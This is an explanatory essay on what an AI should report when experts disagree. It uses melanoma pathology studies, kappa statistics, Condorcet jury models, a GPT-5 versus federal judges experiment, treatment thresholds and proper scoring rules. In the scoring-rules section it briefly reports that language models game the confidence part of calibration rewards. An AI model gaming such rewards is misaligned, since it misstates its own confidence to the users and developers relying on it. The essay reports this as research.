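# What an AI Should Say When Expert Judgment Is Irreducibly Split

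## How expert disagreement is measured

In many fields, the most qualified people regularly reach different verdicts on the same case. Pathologists disagree over whether a tissue sample shows cancer, psychiatrists over whether a patient has major depression, and judges over how long a prison sentence should be. A later test sometimes settles who was right, but often no such test exists and the experts' verdicts are the only evidence. AI systems now handle the same cases, and the people who build them have to decide what a model should say when experts would disagree.

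Suppose a doctor removes a dark mole from a patient's back, and a laboratory mounts a thin stained slice of it on a glass slide. Ten experienced pathologists, physicians who diagnose disease from tissue, read the slide separately. Six call it melanoma, a skin cancer that can spread and kill, and four call it benign. An AI that reads the same slide could commit to one answer, presumably melanoma, report how expert opinion is divided, give its own probability, or decline to give a verdict and pass the slide to a person. Which of these is best depends partly on why the pathologists disagree and how often such splits occur.

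The American physician Joann Elmore once had a skin biopsy that received three independent readings, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. That experience prompted a large study of how pathologists read such slides, *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), by Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues.

### Agreement and correctness

Inter-rater agreement is how often different experts give the same verdict on the same case. Test-retest agreement is how often one expert gives the same verdict when shown the same case again. Neither measures accuracy, because several pathologists can all make the same mistake, and one pathologist can make it repeatedly.

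To measure correctness, researchers need a gold standard, meaning a way of finding the right answer that does not depend on the judgments being tested. A weather forecaster has one, because it either rains the next day or doesn't. For the mole, the natural standard would be how it would have developed if left alone, but nobody can observe that once the doctor has cut it out. Medical writers use the term more loosely. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, note that the pathologist's reading counts as the gold standard for skin cancer, and then document how much those readings vary. The reading cannot be a gold standard in the strict sense, because it is the judgment being tested.

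Researchers score answers against a reference label, the answer that a test counts as correct, which is often a majority vote. Haggenmüller and colleagues had eight pathologists sort 792 suspicious skin lesions into invasive melanoma, non-invasive melanoma (which has not grown below the skin's top layer), ordinary mole, or something else. If five or more agreed, their verdict became the label. In the 72 cases where no verdict had five votes, the most experienced member of the panel decided. That person labeled 37 of the 72 as invasive melanoma, and had chosen that diagnosis more often than anyone else on the panel. Of the 103 invasive melanomas up to a millimeter thick in the finished data set, 34 got that label without a majority. These may still be the best labels anyone could make. But a model's score against them measures its agreement with the panel, or in some cases with one member,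 which limits what can be concluded from the score.

One remedy is to try several reference labels and see whether the result changes. In the skin study, Elmore and colleagues compared the diagnoses of 187 practicing pathologists with the consensus of three specialists, the most common diagnosis among the 74 participants with specialist training, and the most common diagnosis among all 187. For the middle classes, which run from moderately abnormal moles to thin invasive melanomas, more than 40% of readings disagreed with the reference label, whichever of the three was used. An unusual choice of panel therefore does not explain the disagreement in these classes.

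### Kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases on which two people give the same verdict. It can mislead, because two people who say "benign" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time, even if they never look at the slides. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

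Suppose two pathologists, A and B, each say whether 100 slides show melanoma.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A says no | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two pathologists agree on 10 + 70 = 80 of the 100 slides, so observed agreement is 80%. Each says yes on 20% of the slides. If each answered at random at that rate, both would say yes on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of slides and both would say no on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so chance agreement is 68%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375, which means they achieved 37.5% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Similarly, of the 30 slides on which at least one of them saw melanoma, both saw it on only 10.

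A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value means that the two disagree more than chance would have them do. For larger panels researchers use Fleiss' kappa, which starts from the share of all possible pairs of experts who agree on a case. Ten pathologists form 45 pairs. When six say melanoma and four say benign, 15 pairs agree on melanoma and 6 agree on benign, which makes 21 of 45, or 47%. Ten people tossing coins would average 50%. A six-to-four vote can sound like a modest majority, but on that one slide the panel agrees no better than coins would. (A single slide has no kappa of its own: chance agreement comes from how often the panel uses each category across the whole set.)

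Kappa depends on how common each category is, which causes a problem that James (2026) describes as the kappa paradox in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures. If A and B still agree on 80 of 100 slides, but now with 40 joint verdicts of melanoma and 40 of benign, chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises from 0.375 to 0.6, even though they disagree exactly as often as before. A low kappa for a rare condition can therefore occur with high raw agreement, and comparing kappas across studies with different mixes of cases is risky.

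The words researchers attach to kappa values deserve even less trust. James points out that no set of thresholds for these words is universally accepted. For non-invasive melanoma, the panel of eight pathologists had a kappa of 0.43, which Haggenmüller and colleagues call only marginally moderate. The psychiatrists who tested the diagnoses for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, would have called the same number "good".

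### Noise, and other reasons for a split

Some expert disagreement is noise, meaning unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. *Noise*, the 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, compares judgment to shooting at a target. If a team's shots all land low and to the left, the team is biased. If they land all over the target, it is noisy. Anyone can measure noise by giving several people the same case, even without knowing the right answer, but measuring bias requires a gold standard. If ten pathologists all lean a little too far toward melanoma, counting their votes won't reveal the bias.

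The book divides noise into three kinds, using the example of two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. Level noise is a difference in average severity, as when Judge A is harsher overall than Judge B. Occasion noise is variation within one judge, who may be harsher on a bad day than on a good one. Pattern noise is a difference in how the judges rank the ten cases, which may arise because A goes easy on certain offenses and B loses her usual leniency when the victim was vulnerable. Sibony and Sunstein think pattern noise is often the largest of the three. Total noise can be large. In one study of criminal sentencing that they cite, the average sentence was seven years and the typical gap between two randomly chosen judges was three and a half years.

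Pathologists show level noise too. The eight members of the melanoma panel saw identical slides, yet the share that each called invasive melanoma ranged from 18.8% to 28.9%, and the share that each called non-invasive melanoma ranged from 4.7% to 18.6%. But in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that differences in overall strictness explained just 2.4% of the variation in the grades that 186 physicians gave to AI answers in a large medical test. They attributed 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise together. That second figure is surely too high, because their calculation has no term for the quality of each answer, so it also includes real differences between good and bad answers.

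The six-to-four split on the mole could have several causes. One is noise, in which case the same ten experts might split five to five next month. Another is missing information. An additional stain, or a photograph of the mole before surgery, might persuade one side to agree with the other. The categories may also be vague, so that all ten see the same cells and find them equally worrying but disagree about what counts as "melanoma". Or the experts may have different values, with those who most fear missing a cancer saying "melanoma" on weaker evidence than those who most fear a needless operation.

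These causes overlap, and separating them takes dedicated experiments. Sibony and Sunstein themselves say that pattern noise reflects the values, preferences and tastes of the people judging, so one analyst could count as noise what another counts as a difference in values. A disagreement is irreducible only if it remains after the experts have more information, clarify their definitions, discuss the case and judge it repeatedly. Studies of agreement seldom test all of these conditions, so their figures cover every kind of disagreement, and the irreducible part must be smaller.

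### How often experts disagree

The eight members of the international melanoma panel had a median of 34 years' experience. They all gave the same verdict on 424 of the 792 lesions, or 53.5%. Unanimity is a strict standard for eight people, and at least five agreed in 90.9% of cases. Fleiss' kappa was 0.70 overall. Agreement depended largely on how advanced the disease was. The panel was unanimous on 30 of the 37 invasive melanomas more than four millimeters thick, but on only 23 of the 103 up to one millimeter thick and 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas. Screening mostly finds these early cases.

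Missing information may explain part of this. The panel had only slides with one standard stain and a few facts about each patient, and could not order anything more. One of the eight hospitals that supplied the lesions routinely runs extra stains on doubtful cases and has a second pathologist check every melanoma. Its original diagnoses differed from the panel's in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the five other hospitals that sent enough cases to compare. The extra stains may explain the lower rate, but so could the second pathologist or an easier mix of patients.

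Breast biopsies show much the same pattern of disagreement. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015) gave 115 pathologists from eight US states 60 slides each. Three internationally known specialists had set the reference labels by reading every slide alone, then meeting for four full days to resolve their disagreements. The participants matched the reference in 75.3% of readings overall, 96% for invasive cancer and 48% for atypia, a growth of abnormal cells that is not cancer but raises the risk of developing it later. Most of the mismatched readings for atypia called the tissue harmless.

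In their discussion of the breast results, Elmore and colleagues warn against reading 75.3% as an accuracy rate. The three specialists had all agreed on only 75% of the slides before their meetings, and no evidence shows that their classifications predict what happens to patients any better than the participants' do. The number also depends on the choice of slides. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but makes up only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies in practice, so the test was harder than ordinary work. In the skin study, whose test slides also leaned toward difficult lesions, participants matched the specialist consensus in 52% of readings. When Elmore and colleagues reweighted the results to the mix of skin biopsies that American patients actually have, the estimate rose to 82.8%. Because most biopsies are easy, an average over all cases is of little use for hard ones like the ten pathologists'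 mole.

Psychiatrists diagnose from conversation, with no slide to examine. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013) had two clinicians separately interview the same patient in an ordinary clinical setting, with neither knowing any previous diagnosis. The combined kappa for post-traumatic stress disorder was 0.67. For major depression in adults it was 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across the four sites. Depression is among the most common diagnoses in the manual, and its criteria had not changed from the previous edition.

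The low figure may have several causes. Regier and colleagues stress that most of these patients had more than one condition. If one clinician records depression, anxiety, alcohol problems and post-traumatic stress, while another decides that post-traumatic stress covers all the symptoms, they will agree on that disorder and disagree on the other three. Such disagreement is partly about where the categories begin and end. The patient may also have told the two interviewers different things. The trials' title includes the term "test-retest reliability", but a different clinician did each interview, so the results are closer to inter-rater agreement and don't show how consistent any one psychiatrist is. They also reflect changes in the patient's account.

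### The same expert, twice

To measure how consistent an expert is, researchers have to show that expert the same case again without saying so. In the skin study, Elmore and colleagues waited at least eight months after the first round, then gave 118 of the pathologists the same slides in a new order without telling them. The pathologists' terms varied so much that 36 of them used 18 different names for a single slide, so the researchers had to sort all diagnoses into five classes by the treatment each would call for.

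| Class at first reading | Same pathologist, months later | A different pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77% | 71% |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35% | 25% |
| III: severely abnormal mole or non-invasive melanoma | 60% | 45% |
| IV: thin invasive melanoma | 63% | 46% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83% | 77% |
| All classes | 67% | 55% |
| Kappa | 0.57 | 0.42 |

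When the pathologists reread a slide, they put it in the same class as before 67% of the time. Two different pathologists agreed 55% of the time, only 12 points less. On these slides, at least, much of what looks like disagreement between experts also occurs when one expert rereads a slide. This fits poorly with the idea that stable differences between people are usually the larger part of noise. However, five narrow classes make any judge look inconsistent, because a small shift in judgment near a boundary is enough to change the class.

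Serious reversals were much rarer. The same pathologist moved a slide between the two benign classes (I and II) and invasive melanoma (IV and V) in about 4% of pairs of readings, and two different pathologists disagreed this way in 6.5%. The choice of pathologist matters relatively more here. A six-to-four split between melanoma and benign on one slide is therefore unusual, even in a test set full of hard lesions, and pathologists' inconsistency with their own earlier readings would probably not explain all of it.

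None of this seems to have reduced the pathologists' confidence much. Before they saw any slides, 86% described themselves as moderately to extremely confident in their assessments of such lesions, though 69% said this work made them more nervous than other kinds of pathology. Not every changed verdict is a mistake. Over eight months, a pathologist may read new research, see how earlier patients fared, or deliberately adopt a different threshold, and we can't tell just by comparing two verdicts whether the change was an improvement or an error.

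## The case for giving one answer

The doctor who removed the mole has to decide whether the patient needs a second operation, even if the pathologists never agree on a diagnosis. If the mole was melanoma, a surgeon will usually cut out more skin around the scar. If it was benign, the patient can go home.

The simplest view is that an AI should answer the question, as current models tend to do even when physicians disagree. A model that has examined the slide, the patient's history and the relevant research has already weighed the evidence. If it then replies that experts are split, it leaves the hardest part of the work to someone who probably knows less about the slide. A definite answer also has the merit that it can be proved wrong. If melanoma later appears in the patient's lymph nodes, everyone can see that "benign" was a mistake, whereas no later event could refute "experts disagree".

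The argument has three premises:

1. There is a right answer.
2. The model's judgment is at least as good as an expert's.
3. The user needs a decision.

If all three are true, there seems to be little reason for the model to hold back its conclusion. A close vote can come from quite lopsided evidence, so a six-to-four split does not show that the evidence is nearly balanced or that a definite answer would overstate it.

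### From votes to probability

Suppose that each of the ten pathologists is right 70% of the time, on melanomas and benign moles alike, and that they judge independently. Suppose also that before anyone looked at the slide, the two answers were equally likely. If the mole is melanoma, six people were right and four were wrong, and the chance of that exact pattern of votes is 0.7⁶ × 0.3⁴. If it is benign, the chance is 0.3⁶ × 0.7⁴. Dividing the first number by the second gives

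(0.7 / 0.3)⁶⁻⁴ = (0.7 / 0.3)² ≈ 5.4

The odds are therefore 5.4 to 1 in favor of melanoma, a probability of about 84%. Each vote for "benign" cancels one vote for "melanoma", so only the two remaining votes shift the odds. This probability is much higher than the opinion share (the fraction of experts who hold the view), which is 60%.

This reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied juries. List (2004), in *On the significance of the absolute margin*, gives a more general version:

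probability that the majority is right = r pᵐ / (r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ)

Here p is each expert's accuracy, m is the majority's lead in votes, and r is how probable the majority's answer was before the vote. The formula doesn't include the size of the panel. In List's example, a jury that votes 507 to 493 for guilt provides stronger evidence than one that votes 12 to 0, because its lead is 14 votes rather than 12.

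Good experts also split more often than one might think. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate how often a panel will split, with at least two votes on each side. By their formula, ten independent experts who are each right 70% of the time will split on about 85% of cases. Twenty experts who are each right 90% of the time will split on 61% of cases, even though their majority is almost never wrong. A close vote should lower one's trust somewhat. Before the votes are counted, the majority of our ten pathologists has about a 90% chance of being right, and a count of six to four lowers that to 84%, which is still much better than a toss-up.

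The figure depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong, including equal odds before the vote. If only one in ten moles of this kind is melanoma, the same vote raises the probability of melanoma from 10% to only 38%, so "benign" is still more likely to be right even though most of the experts said melanoma.

Experts may also err more in one direction. Imagine pathologists who recognize 90% of melanomas but, because they fear missing a cancer, also call 40% of benign moles melanoma. Out of ten votes for melanoma, a melanoma should get about nine and a benign mole about four. If six of the ten pathologists vote for melanoma, the mole is more likely benign. Even if both diagnoses were equally likely at the start, the probability of melanoma is only 9%. List shows that when the two error rates differ, the probability depends on the size of the panel as well as the majority's lead.

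We also don't know that these experts are right 70% of the time. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson start by treating all levels of accuracy as equally likely, then use the votes to revise that assumption. If each pathologist's accuracy is the same unknown number between 50% and 100%, a six-to-four vote makes melanoma about 73% likely. A vote of 501 to 499 has the same lead of two but makes it less than 53% likely, because such an even split suggests that the voters are hardly more accurate than chance. This seems to me more sensible than treating the two votes as equally convincing.

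### When the experts are not independent

The experts' independence matters most. Suppose the six pathologists who said "melanoma" all trained under one teacher, who taught them to treat a certain pattern of cells as cancer, while the other four trained under a teacher who considered the pattern harmless. Once we have heard from one member of each group, the others tell us nothing new. The vote then counts as one against one, and the probability of melanoma falls from 84% to 50%.

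The probability of melanoma falls further if the six share a teacher but the other four trained separately and reached their verdicts independently, because the count is then effectively one against four. The odds become about 12.7 to 1 for "benign", which makes melanoma only 7% likely. The same ten votes can therefore support either answer or neither, depending on details of the experts' training that the vote count doesn't include.

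Even pathologists from ten different schools would be looking at the same slide. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors doesn't help. In Condorcet's model the jurors' mistakes are unrelated, so if we knew that ten jurors had voted to acquit a guilty defendant, we would learn nothing about how the eleventh would vote. In a real trial we would suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too. Dietrich and List prove that as a jury grows, the chance that its majority is right approaches, and cannot exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading.

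The laboratory's thin slice might similarly have missed the malignant part of the mole. If one slice in ten would lead even a perfect reader to the wrong diagnosis, then a unanimous verdict from a thousand pathologists can't raise the probability of melanoma above 90%, and the six-to-four vote puts it at about 78% instead of 84%. Examining a second slice would therefore help more than asking another hundred pathologists to read the first.

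A split among experts doesn't show that the evidence is balanced, so it is not by itself a reason for a model to withhold a verdict. But a model that simply repeats the majority view has no good basis for presenting it as true. That would require knowing how accurate the experts are, which way they err and how much they depend on one another, and usually nobody has measured these things.

A model that reads the slide itself doesn't count votes, but it may not be independent either. If it learned from slides that the first teacher's students labeled, its reading also derives from that teacher. Asking a second model may not help much, because AI models share training data and can all make the same mistake, as Sasahara and colleagues point out.

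### GPT-5 and 61 federal judges

Some striking evidence that a model can match experts comes from law. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had already decided in an experiment described in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022).

In the invented case, a woman is severely injured in a car her friend is driving. A court has assessed damages for her pain, scarring and loss of enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law has no cap. The judge only has to decide which state's law applies.

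Klerman and Spamann varied three things. The first was whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard that the court should apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both people lived. The second was whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska. Both people always lived in the other state, so the rule and the standard pointed to opposite results. The third was which of the two people was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

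This made eight versions of the case. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide one of them, with written arguments from both sides and the full text of the precedents. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same materials 25 times for each version. GPT-5 reached the result that the experiment's design marked as legally correct all 200 times, while the judges reached it 52% of the time. Neither the judges nor GPT-5 significantly favored the more sympathetic party.

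Posner and Saran doubt that all of the judges' departures were errors. The legal text behind South Dakota's standard says only that the state where both parties live is "likely" to have the most significant relationship, and lists other connections for the court to consider, such as the place of injury. A judge who gave more weight to those may have been using the discretion the standard allows. Some judges may also have wanted to spare a badly hurt woman from the cap. Only 31% of the judges applied it, when the marked answers called for 46%, but the sample is so small that the difference could be chance.

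This objection affects most of the data, because 48 of the 61 judges had a South Dakota version. Of those, 22 reached the marked result. Under the Wyoming rule, where the right answer is much clearer, 10 of 13 did. Two of the other three invoked a public policy exception to avoid the cap. The fairest comparison is therefore probably 100% against 77%, though the 77% comes from only 13 judges.

But discretion doesn't excuse all of these departures. Posner and Saran read the opinions, and in 14 of the 26 South Dakota decisions that departed from the marked result, the judge wrote that the two people lived in different states. They had lived in the same state at the time of the accident, which is what counts, and the driver moved away afterward. GPT-5 didn't make this plain legal mistake.

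The 200 correct answers are also weaker evidence than they might seem, because they all came from one model repeatedly answering eight versions of one dispute. Posner and Saran agree that this is more like questioning the same person many times than polling 200 judges. The judges had no clerks or colleagues to consult, though they would in a real case.

Other models varied widely. Gemini 3 Pro also reached the marked result every time and GPT-4o did so 90% of the time, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout did so only 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right every time under the South Dakota standard and wrong every time under the Wyoming rule, apparently because it favored the law of the parties' home state whatever the court's own law required. A user who saw only one of its answers could not have noticed this pattern. Vals AI, which ranks models on legal tasks, now lists newer models such as GPT 5.2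 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so these scores don't show the current limit of what AI can do.

It is also debatable whether following the law so strictly makes for a good judge. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran had given GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 federal judges and a group of law students had also decided. GPT-4o and the students followed precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant was, while the judges did the opposite. Prompts meant to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge failed. In a lecture that the University of Chicago Law School describes in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked whether anyone would want law students as judges. Someone who thinks judges should simply apply the law might well say yes, at least if the students made fewer mistakes.

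### Testing the premises

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct answer the main metaphysical assumption behind calculations like Condorcet's. The first premise makes the same assumption. In the mole example, there is at least a fact about whether the growth would have spread, even if nobody can now observe it. But if "melanoma" is a vague category, there may be no fact about whether these cells are melanoma.

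The premise fails when the split is about values. Two pathologists might agree about every cell on a slide of a mole, and agree that such a growth has a 15% chance of spreading, but still give different diagnoses. One calls it melanoma because she most fears missing a cancer, and the other calls it benign because he most fears a needless operation. No further fact about the mole would show that either is mistaken. A model that answers "melanoma" applies her priority to a question the patient might have wanted to decide, and if every hospital used that model, her priority would apply at all of them.

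Some philosophers hold that questions of value have right answers too. On their view the first premise still holds, but the second becomes much harder to defend, because the model's moral judgment would have to be as good as an expert's. GPT-5's success in working out which state's law applies is little evidence that its moral judgment is that good.

The second premise is more plausible for questions of fact and law, though the evidence is mixed. In a study reported by Stanford (2026), law professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful to students' learning, against 12% of fellow professors' answers. But the study assessed the quality of arguments, and two opposing arguments can both be good. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that models' interpretations of legal texts were unstable and differed from human judgments. Such differences aren't always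 a fault, but they may be when a court wants to know how ordinary readers would understand a contract. Without a gold standard, it is also hard to show that a model is better in the cases at issue here, where experts are divided.

Even if the premise is true, it may not be enough. Suppose the model is exactly as good as one of our ten independent pathologists, right 70% of the time, and it concludes that the mole is benign. Its vote makes the count six to five, and melanoma is still 70% likely. To outweigh the original six-to-four vote, an independent model would have to be right more than 84% of the time. A model that is only as good as an expert should therefore take the experts' verdicts into account before giving its own. When there is only one pathologist, as there may be in everyday practice, being as good as that person is a reasonable standard.

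As for the third premise, the surgeon does need a decision, but deciding whether to operate is different from diagnosing the mole. If missing a melanoma is twenty times as bad as operating needlessly, operating is the better choice whenever the chance of melanoma is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. At 9%, the mole is far more likely to be benign, but surgery is still the right choice. A model that gave only the likelier diagnosis would lead the surgeon to send the patient home. If the model gives one answer, it should recommend what to do, and for that it needs information about how much the patient fears each kind of mistake. The surgeon may also have time to order another stain, in which case nobody needs a final answer yet.

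Courts fit the premise better, because a judge has to rule for one side. Private arbitration may fit it best. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for settling disputes, and two companies that disagree over a small invoice may care more about a quick, cheap ruling than a perfect one. Posner is less willing to let a machine make the final decision in court. He wants a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case could go either way.

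## The case for reporting a distribution

A model that analyzes the slide of the mole could report how likely melanoma is, or how many pathologists would call it melanoma, instead of naming one diagnosis. A judge does something similar when she rules for one side but writes that the case was close. Either report from the model would be a distribution, which is a set of possible answers with a number for each. The numbers can mean different things, though, and a surgeon who mistakes one kind for another may make a worse decision than if she had received a single diagnosis.

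### Three meanings of "distribution"

A model's credence is the probability it assigns to a claim, such as a 30% chance that the mole is melanoma. The opinion share for melanoma is 60%, because six of the ten pathologists chose it. A model can also report how its recommendation depends on the user's values. For example, it can say that surgery is the better choice for anyone who thinks a missed melanoma is at least three times as bad as a needless operation.

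Credence and opinion share can differ widely. If six of ten pathologists diagnose melanoma, the opinion share is 60%, but the probability of melanoma can be anywhere from 9% to 84%, depending on how common melanoma is and how the pathologists tend to err.

This also happens with real images. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examines magnified photographs of skin that both image-recognition models and expert dermatologists misread. The dermatologists' agreement with the reference label had a kappa of 0.61 on ordinary photographs but 0.08 on the difficult ones, which is hardly better than chance. Their agreement with one another on the difficult ones was still 0.275. If the labels are right, polling dermatologists would tell us almost nothing about the correct diagnosis of these images. The researchers chose the images for their difficulty, so the result doesn't show how common such cases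 are.

Opinion shares are still useful for some purposes. A patient who hears "melanoma" from one of the ten pathologists may wonder whether to get a second opinion. Five of the other nine would agree and four would not, so a second opinion from one of them has a 44% chance of contradicting the first. But the surgeon deciding whether to operate needs to know how likely the mole is to be melanoma.

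### From a probability to a decision

Doctors have a standard method for this, which the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced in 1975. As restated by Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, the method recommends treatment when the probability of disease is above

1 / (1 + B/H)

Here B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. If a missed cancer is five times as bad as needless treatment, B/H is 5 and the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%.

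Suppose the model estimates a 30% chance that a mole is melanoma. Suppose also that missing a melanoma is as bad as five needless operations. Among 100 patients with such moles, 30 have melanoma. Sending everyone home would miss 30 cancers, which is as bad as 150 needless operations, while operating on everyone would mean only 70 needless operations. A model that answered "benign" would be right for 70 of the 100 patients, but a surgeon who acted on that answer would be making the wrong choice.

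A recommendation to operate would suit only some patients. Someone who considers a missed melanoma twice as bad as a needless operation should choose surgery only when the probability of melanoma is above one third, so at 30% they should decline it. If the model gives the probability, each patient can decide according to how bad they consider each error.

| Probability of melanoma | Operate if a missed melanoma is at least this many times as bad as a needless operation |
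|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 9% | 10 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 84% | 0.2 |

Thresholds also vary between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. Pauker and Kassirer later extended the method to two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), where further testing is the best choice if the probability falls between them. If there is time for another stain, the surgeon can use the probability to decide whether to order it.

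Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors define some diseases by the outcome that treatment is supposed to prevent, a complication that matters for disputed categories. Including that outcome in both the probability of disease and the harm of leaving the disease untreated would count it twice. For these diseases, the researchers compare the risk of the outcome with a different threshold, the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of bad outcomes that treatment prevents.

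The two pathologists who gave the mole different names agreed on a 15% chance of spread. If surgery prevented half the cases of spread and caused equally serious harm to 2% of patients, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of spread was above 4%. The surgeon should therefore operate whichever pathologist is right about the name. Here a probability of spread would be more useful than a diagnosis or a count of votes.

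### Rewarding honest probabilities

A probability is useful only if it reflects the model's actual uncertainty, and the usual way of training models to answer questions doesn't encourage this. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) explains that a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else trains a model only for accuracy, which is expected to make it overconfident.

The remedy is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this as a rule under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better.

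Suppose 60% of the labels for a certain kind of slide are "yes". The average costs of three possible reports are:

- Reporting 0.6 costs 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- Reporting 0.5 costs 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.25.
- Reporting 1.0 costs 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40.

If the true share is p and the model reports q, the average squared error is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so reporting the true share minimizes the error.

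Not every reasonable-looking rule has this property. If the penalty were the plain difference instead of its square, it would average 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.40 for reporting 1.0, so the model would score better by exaggerating. Ziegel, in *Proper scoring rules*, credits Brier with showing in 1950 that forecasters can't game the squared version. The forecasting tournament Good Judgment Open uses it, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

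The scoring rule penalizes false certainty much more than excessive caution. A model that always assigns a probability of 0.5 scores only 0.01 worse per case than one that correctly assigns 0.6, and distinguishing that difference from chance would take roughly 400 cases. A model's score on a few dozen slides is therefore little evidence of how finely it can tell probabilities apart.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) applies the idea to language models. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and earns 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, minus the Brier score of the confidence. If the model thinks melanoma is 60% likely, "melanoma, 60%" earns 0.36 on average, "melanoma, 100%" earns 0.20, and "benign, 40%" earns 0.16. The model does best by giving the likelier answer with its honest confidence. Rewards of this kind may not always work as well in practice. *On the effectiveness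 of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies a wider family of them and finds that models game the confidence part on practical datasets.

A scoring rule also doesn't determine what the probability should be about. A model learns to predict whatever labels its developers score it against, so the honest report depends on which label they choose. If the label for our mole is the verdict of a randomly chosen panel member, the best report is 60%. If it is the panel's majority vote, the best report is 100%, because the majority said melanoma. If it is how the mole would really have developed, the best report might be 84%, or 9%.

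### Majority votes and soft labels

Developers usually score models against majority votes. In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that models adjusted to match those votes understate how much people disagree.

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives many answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Engineers often correct an overconfident model by temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a single number before converting them to probabilities. A larger number makes the model less confident, and engineers choose the one that best fits a set of labeled cases. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, points out that the theory behind this method assumes each case has one certain label. With majority labels, a slide on which experts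 split six to four in favor of melanoma is labeled simply "melanoma", so fitting the number to such slides pushes the model's confidence toward 100%.

Tao and colleagues first tried this on artificial data, including a group of points that 70% of annotators would label one way and 30% another, so the majority label for that group was always the same. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between the model's confidence and the majority labels from 3.25 to 1.11 percentage points, but it increased the gap measured against individual annotators' labels from 6.26 to 9.64 points. A developer who checked only the majority labels would have thought the model had improved.

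The same problem appeared with real votes. On small, blurry photographs, each labeled by about 51 people, temperature scaling with majority labels left a gap of 4.29 points for one model, while using the full spread of votes left 1.51. On pairs of sentences, where 100 people had judged whether one sentence followed from the other, the gaps were 10.55 and 3.22 points. More flexible correction methods didn't help as long as they used majority labels, which suggests that the majority labels were the problem. Using one vote per case from a randomly chosen annotator worked about as well as using the full spread, because across many cases where annotators split six to four, about 60% of the single votes will be for the majority answer.

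The evidence for medicine is weaker. The main skin data set had no separate readings by several dermatologists, so Tao and colleagues generated nine artificial votes for each image. Each vote for an image labeled melanoma had a 73% chance of being "melanoma", whether the image showed an obvious cancer or a borderline one. They also define the "true label" as the vote of a randomly chosen annotator. A model perfectly calibrated by that definition would give our mole 60% even if it had only a 9% chance of being melanoma. The experiments show that training on majority labels makes models less accurate at estimating how much people disagree, but they don't show that it makes models less accurate at estimating whether a patient has a disease.

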